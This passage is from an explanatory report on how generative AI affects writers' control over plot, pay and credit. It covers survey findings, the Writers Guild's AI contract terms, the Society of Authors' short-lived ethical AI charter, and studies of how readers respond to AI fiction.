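Publishers Weekly's account of the Gotham survey, the University of Cambridge's announcement and Collett's summary give no figure for concern about control over plot or characters, so they can't show how it ranks among writers' worries. They report high figures for worries about income, training, errors and dull prose.

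Some of the answers may express the objection to losing control in other terms. A writer who complains of bland AI fiction may be thinking of the familiar events that models use to fill gaps in an outline. The historical novelist Stephen May told Collett's researchers he worried that AI would remove the necessary "friction" and "pain" from a first draft. Many writers decide what happens while drafting, so this comes close to the objection, but May was talking about effort and its effect on the finished book. Twenty-three percent of writers in an earlier Authors Guild survey, from 2023, used generative AI, and 29 percent of those used it for plot ideas and characters. Some writers evidently welcome help with these parts of the work, even though others resent it.

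The figures show the dispute over training data much more clearly. Fifty-nine percent of the Cambridge novelists said they knew that companies had used their work to train models without permission or payment. The British government had proposed letting AI firms use any text whose owner had not opted out, and 93 percent of the novelists said they would probably or definitely opt out. Eighty-six percent of all respondents wanted companies to ask first and pay. Ganley (2026) records in *CEO Blog* that the government dropped its plan in March 2026. Ganley is the chief executive of the Society of Authors, a British trade union for writers.

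Even if licensing settled this grievance, a tool trained only on licensed books could still add a quarrel that the writer didn't want.

### Inventing a story and repairing a draft

Control over the plot could affect writers' pay by changing their bargaining power. Suppose a producer wants the hardware shop story with the silent second scene. Few people could have invented that scene, so its writer can ask for more money or resist changes. If the producer instead has the generated version with the quarrel and only wants the dialogue fixed, many competent writers could do the job, and the producer has no reason to let any of them change what happens.

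A flat fee could strengthen this effect by giving the writer a reason to leave the model's plot alone. For example, a writer might normally earn $3,000 for a story that takes 30 hours, or $100 an hour, and be offered $1,000 to revise a generated draft. If the writer polishes only the sentences and finishes in ten hours, the hourly rate stays the same, although the writer now needs three jobs to earn as much as before. If the writer also removes the quarrel and finds a new reason for the last scene, the job might take 20 hours, and the rate falls to $50.

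NYU Stern's *Rivalry as a Craft* describes interviews with 25 professional writers that partly test this reasoning. The writers had an average of 17 years' experience, and all had at least a year's exposure to generative AI. The group extended well beyond fiction writers and included a screenwriter, a paralegal and someone who writes web pages to rank well in search results.

Some of these writers resisted AI by making their own labour more visible, building personal brands, or looking for small audiences that value human work. Several chose subjects they thought AI handled badly, such as a particular place or community. That supports the idea that distinctive decisions protect a writer, since a story that depends on how one town's hardware shop operates is harder for AI to generate. But some writers who resisted AI also lowered the quality of their work to compete with its speed.

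The writers who adopted AI took on what the researchers call "AI managerial labor", which means designing prompts, cleaning up the output and checking it. The paralegal set aside two or three hours at a time for prompting because it was hard to resume after a break. This work resembles repairing drafts, but these writers chose the arrangement and decided what to keep. The owner of a publishing house went further and replaced staff with ChatGPT, which left the owner in control of the work and the writers without any work.

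NYU Stern's account gives no pay rates, so it supports the argument's point about replacement better than its point about earnings. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) mentions other research, by Erickson, on firms that had adopted AI, where people kept their jobs but their roles changed and their contributions became less visible. A writer whose work became less visible could lose a credit that would have helped them get their next job.

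In the Gotham survey, nearly half of the freelancers said AI had reduced demand for their work, while 21 percent of the most advanced users reported more demand. Gotham Ghostwriters' *How Ghosts are Mastering AI* (2025) adds that regular AI users earned an average of $47,000 a year more than other writers. This is weak evidence against the idea that working with generated text pays less, because the two groups probably do different jobs. The heaviest users wrote "thought leadership", articles that present executives and companies as experts, while copy editors and journalists used AI least. Corporate clients often pay better than newspapers, whether or not the writer uses AI. The comparison also doesn't separate writers who use AI on their own projects from those who repair other people's drafts.

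### What screenwriters have secured

American screenwriters have a contract that deals directly with the repair problem. After its 2023 strike, the Writers Guild of America (WGA) added rules on AI to its Minimum Basic Agreement, which sets the minimum terms it negotiates with the studios. WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, updated on 13 November 2026, explains that a company can't give a writer an AI-generated screenplay and pay only a rewrite fee. The contract treats the writer as the first writer of the script.

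The same principle applies to credit. The generated script doesn't count as source material, and the company can't use it to deny the writer separated rights, the extra rights for people who write original stories. A producer who generated the three hardware shop scenes and hired a screenwriter to fix them would therefore save much less than in the flat-fee example.

But the rule doesn't entitle the screenwriter to remove the quarrel. The producer can still hire someone on the understanding that the events stay as they are, and that person would get a first writer's pay and credit for a plot they didn't choose. The rule also applies only to generated material that nobody has previously published or exploited, so it might not help a screenwriter who adapts an AI-generated novel already on sale.

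The guild's other AI terms affect control in different ways:

| Term | Year | Effect on control over the story |
|---|---|---|
| A company can't require a writer to use AI | 2023 | The writer can refuse a tool that would choose events |
| A writer can use AI only if the company agrees | 2023 | The company can rule out a tool the writer wants |
| A company must disclose AI-generated material it gives a writer | 2023 | The writer knows which ideas came from a model |
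| A company must notify the guild if it licenses scripts to train commercial AI | 2026 | None |

According to WGA's *Writers and Artificial Intelligence*, employers must tell writers when notes, as well as scripts, are AI-generated. Executives use notes to request changes, often to the plot. An AI-generated note could therefore introduce a quarrel between characters even if the screenwriter never used an AI tool. The writer would know the note was AI-generated but would still have to satisfy the executive who sent it.

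The current WGA agreement runs from 2 May 2026 to 1 May 2030 and keeps all the 2023 protections. According to the WGA's summary, companies must now give the guild written notice of AI training licences. The guild can then ask to discuss the licence, including any payment to writers, but this does not entitle writers to payment. Italy Meets Hollywood's *The New Four-Year Agreement Between Hollywood Writers and Studios* (2026) reports that payment for training had been a key demand and that the studios refused it. The Authors Guild's *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI* explains that in 2023 the WGA reserved the right to argue that training on scripts is unlawful, and it can still do so.

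The 2026 agreement created a separate minimum for a "page-one rewrite", in which a writer replaces all or nearly all of an existing screenplay. This term may also matter, though it doesn't mention AI. The writer gets at least $57,500 for a high-budget film and $31,500 for a low-budget one, more than for a standard rewrite. Writers are thus guaranteed more for work in which they are likely to decide the events again, but only if the contract calls the job a page-one rewrite.

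### Novelists' contracts and their publishers' use of AI

Novelists negotiate book by book, usually through an agent, and have no collective agreement like the screenwriters'. One supporter of an open letter from authors to five large publishers told Veltman (2025) that many novelists' contracts now include clauses meant to keep books out of AI training data. The supporter wanted publishers to do much more, and feared that they might replace editors with AI or publish AI-generated books of their own.

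A contract clause about AI training doesn't cover every use of AI on a manuscript. An editor could paste a chapter into a chatbot that stores nothing, ask how to improve the second half, and send the author the answer. In *Writers' AI Fears Often Run Ahead of the Facts*, Friedman (2026) sees no clear legal basis for suing over this unless the contract prohibits it. Even then, a lawsuit might not be worth the time and money. To protect a plot, a clause would need to cover generated suggestions and revisions as well as training.

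Friedman, who reports on the publishing industry, says every major publisher now uses AI in its ordinary business, even if editors and designers don't use it in creative work. Some publishers use closed systems that don't train on manuscripts. She worries more about people authors hire themselves, such as a freelance editor who passes off AI-generated feedback as their own.

Some bestselling authors think AI is already affecting their books. They spoke anonymously to Wired in October 2026 because they feared retaliation, and The A.V. Club's *Read This* summarises what they said. One found that the publisher's marketing copy included invented quotations that weren't in their novel. Others had the impression that publishers were leaving marketing language and revisions to AI, and said some of the revisions didn't entirely make sense.

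The revisions matter most for control. If an editor relays a model's suggestion that Ruth should find a letter, the novelist has to deal with the model's plot idea despite never having used a story tool. Novelists can normally turn down an editor's suggestions, but one who hopes for another contract may not want to refuse too many. These accounts are weak evidence of how often this happens, because the authors were anonymous and some only suspected that the revisions came from a model.

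Publishing staff described more mundane uses. Employees at Macmillan recalled a party in 2024 to welcome a chatbot called NOA, which the company encouraged them to use for emails, market research, brainstorming and performance goals. Macmillan later phased it out and began trying to introduce Google's Gemini. A company spokesperson said its leadership had not directed anyone to use Gemini for any part of the publishing process. At Pan Macmillan, its British sister company, Lloyd, the global AI lead, replied to the Cambridge survey with an open letter to authors and illustrators, *Response to Dr Clementine Collett's report*. The letter calls human creativity "precious" and assures them that the company hears and understands their fears, but novelists cannot enforce that assurance.

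### The Society of Authors and the AI charter

On 14 October 2026, writers' organisations from several countries launched a voluntary code for publishers, agents, producers and prize bodies. Under the Society of Authors' *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries* (2026), signatories would publish a policy on how they use generative AI and say when generated content makes up a material part of a published work. They would also ask for a creator's consent before using a work to train a model or to create a new work from it.

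The promise about new works would have protected plots and characters to some extent, because a publisher that had signed could not feed a novelist's series into a model and generate the next book without asking. The charter was less clear about editing. It barred signatories from putting commissioned work into generative AI without permission from the rightsholder, who isn't always the author, but for "other AI-assisted workflows" it called only for a description of their approach on a website. Its list of signatories has only seven organisations, including four writers' societies and one book publisher, Alma Books.

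Many members of the society read the charter as an endorsement of AI. The next day, Ganley apologised for not explaining its purpose and insisted the society's position had not changed. She wrote that no use of generative AI could be truly ethical, given how companies had trained the models. But people in publishing were already using it "in the shadows", and she wanted them to say so publicly.

The explanation did not satisfy the critics. On 21 October, Davis (2026) announced in *Charter of Ethical AI Use in the Creative Industries* that the society would withdraw from the charter to allow time to listen to members, and would discuss next steps at its annual meeting on 19 November. The Bookseller's *Society of Authors withdraws from Ethical AI Charter after member backlash* (2026) attributes the decision to the backlash.

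The members who objected and the officials who drafted the charter both opposed generative AI, but they disagreed about whether to set conditions for something they thought wrong. The Writers Guild had accepted that studios would use AI and bargained over the terms, but its members can strike together. The Society of Authors could offer its members only a pledge, which publishers were free not to sign.

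### Whether readers reward a writer's control

If readers prefer stories whose writers made the detailed choices, publishers have a commercial reason to keep paying those writers. The novelist Tracy Chevalier doubts that publishers will. In a comment on the Cambridge survey, she predicts that they will be tempted by novels that need no advance or royalties, and that readers will buy these novels if they are cheaper, much as people buy machine-made jumpers instead of hand-knitted ones.

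Chakrabarty and Dhillon asked 28 writers, nearly all from American master's programmes in creative writing, to imitate 50 acclaimed authors in excerpts of 200 to 450 words. They gave three language models the same prompts. The 28 writers and 131 ordinary readers then compared human and AI excerpts and said which they preferred, without knowing which was which.

When the models worked from a prompt alone, the expert judges preferred the human excerpt in 82.7 percent of comparisons. After the researchers fine-tuned the models by training them further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI excerpt 62 percent of the time. The ordinary readers preferred the AI excerpts under both conditions, often because they found them clearer or easier to follow.

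This is strong evidence that a model can compete with trained writers at imitating someone's style over a page, but much weaker evidence about plotting. The writers and models worked from the same prompts, so neither had to come up with a story, and 450 words is too short to show whether events build on one another. The writers were also imitating someone else, which isn't what most of them do best. Still, the result weakens the bargaining position of novelists whose main strength is prose. The ability to decide what happens over 300 pages may become a larger part of what publishers pay for.

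The researchers told 21 of the writers afterwards which excerpts AI had written. Many lost confidence in their ability to judge writing, and some began to see the value of writing in the process and intention behind it. Readers can't see either on the page, so they could reward them only if they knew how a book came about.

Kevin Duffy, the founder of Bluemoose Books, says its novels will carry an AI-free stamp so that the public can choose, and the Society of Authors launched a Human Authored scheme in March 2026. These labels show whether people value human writing in general, but they don't directly measure control over the story. P10, the romance novelist who invents the characters and storylines and has AI write much of the prose, couldn't use an AI-free stamp. A writer who got the whole plot from a chatbot and then wrote every sentence by hand shouldn't use one either, but the wording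 wouldn't show that the plot came from AI. Penguin Random House has said that it uses AI-detection software, which examines the text and can't reveal who thought of a plot event.

*AI Fiction in the Wild* (Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh, 2026) cites a news report that the horror novel *Shy Girl* was cancelled over suspected AI use. The reported reason did not concern who had planned the story. Some of the Cambridge novelists feared that similar suspicion could damage their reputations. Friedman says that writers often ask her how to prove they wrote their work, and she has no simple answer.

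Other authors sell AI-assisted fiction without such trouble. The A.V. Club says that some romance authors rely heavily on generative AI, and Gupta and colleagues mention reports of writers using it to publish more books faster through Amazon's self-publishing service. Buyers may not have known how the authors worked, so those sales don't show that readers are indifferent to human control.

Gupta and colleagues studied requests for fiction in more than 500,000 English-language conversations with ChatGPT, which users had agreed to share in return for access through a public website. More than a third of the conversations involved fiction, including original stories, role play, fan fiction and erotica. A small number of heavy users accounted for much of the fiction, and people who share their chats with researchers may not be typical, so the figure may not hold for chatbot use in general.

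Some users asked for the same story repeatedly, occasionally for months. One had more than 30 conversations about Meredith Lexington, a news editor who travels back to the 1990s to end her parents' forced marriage. The user described the main events in detail and kept changing them. In one version, Meredith buys a magical scarf. In a later one, her companion Andrew discovers that his father is a killer.

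This user decided much of what happened and left the scenes and sentences to the model. Some of the repetition may reflect frustration with stories that came out wrong. But Gupta and colleagues think many users enjoy reading endless variations, each with a different ending. A novelist can't easily compete for readers who want that, because a published novel gives them no say in the plot.

Readers who want to know what someone else has imagined are a different market. The critic Mark McGurl, whom Gupta and colleagues quote, describes interest in the novel as "an interest in encountering the author's autonomy". The same reader can belong to both markets. A fan-fiction writer who had published a chapter every two weeks for years learned that a devoted reader was putting each one into ChatGPT to get a version of the next. The writer felt violated, but the reader was only passing the time until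 the real chapter came out.
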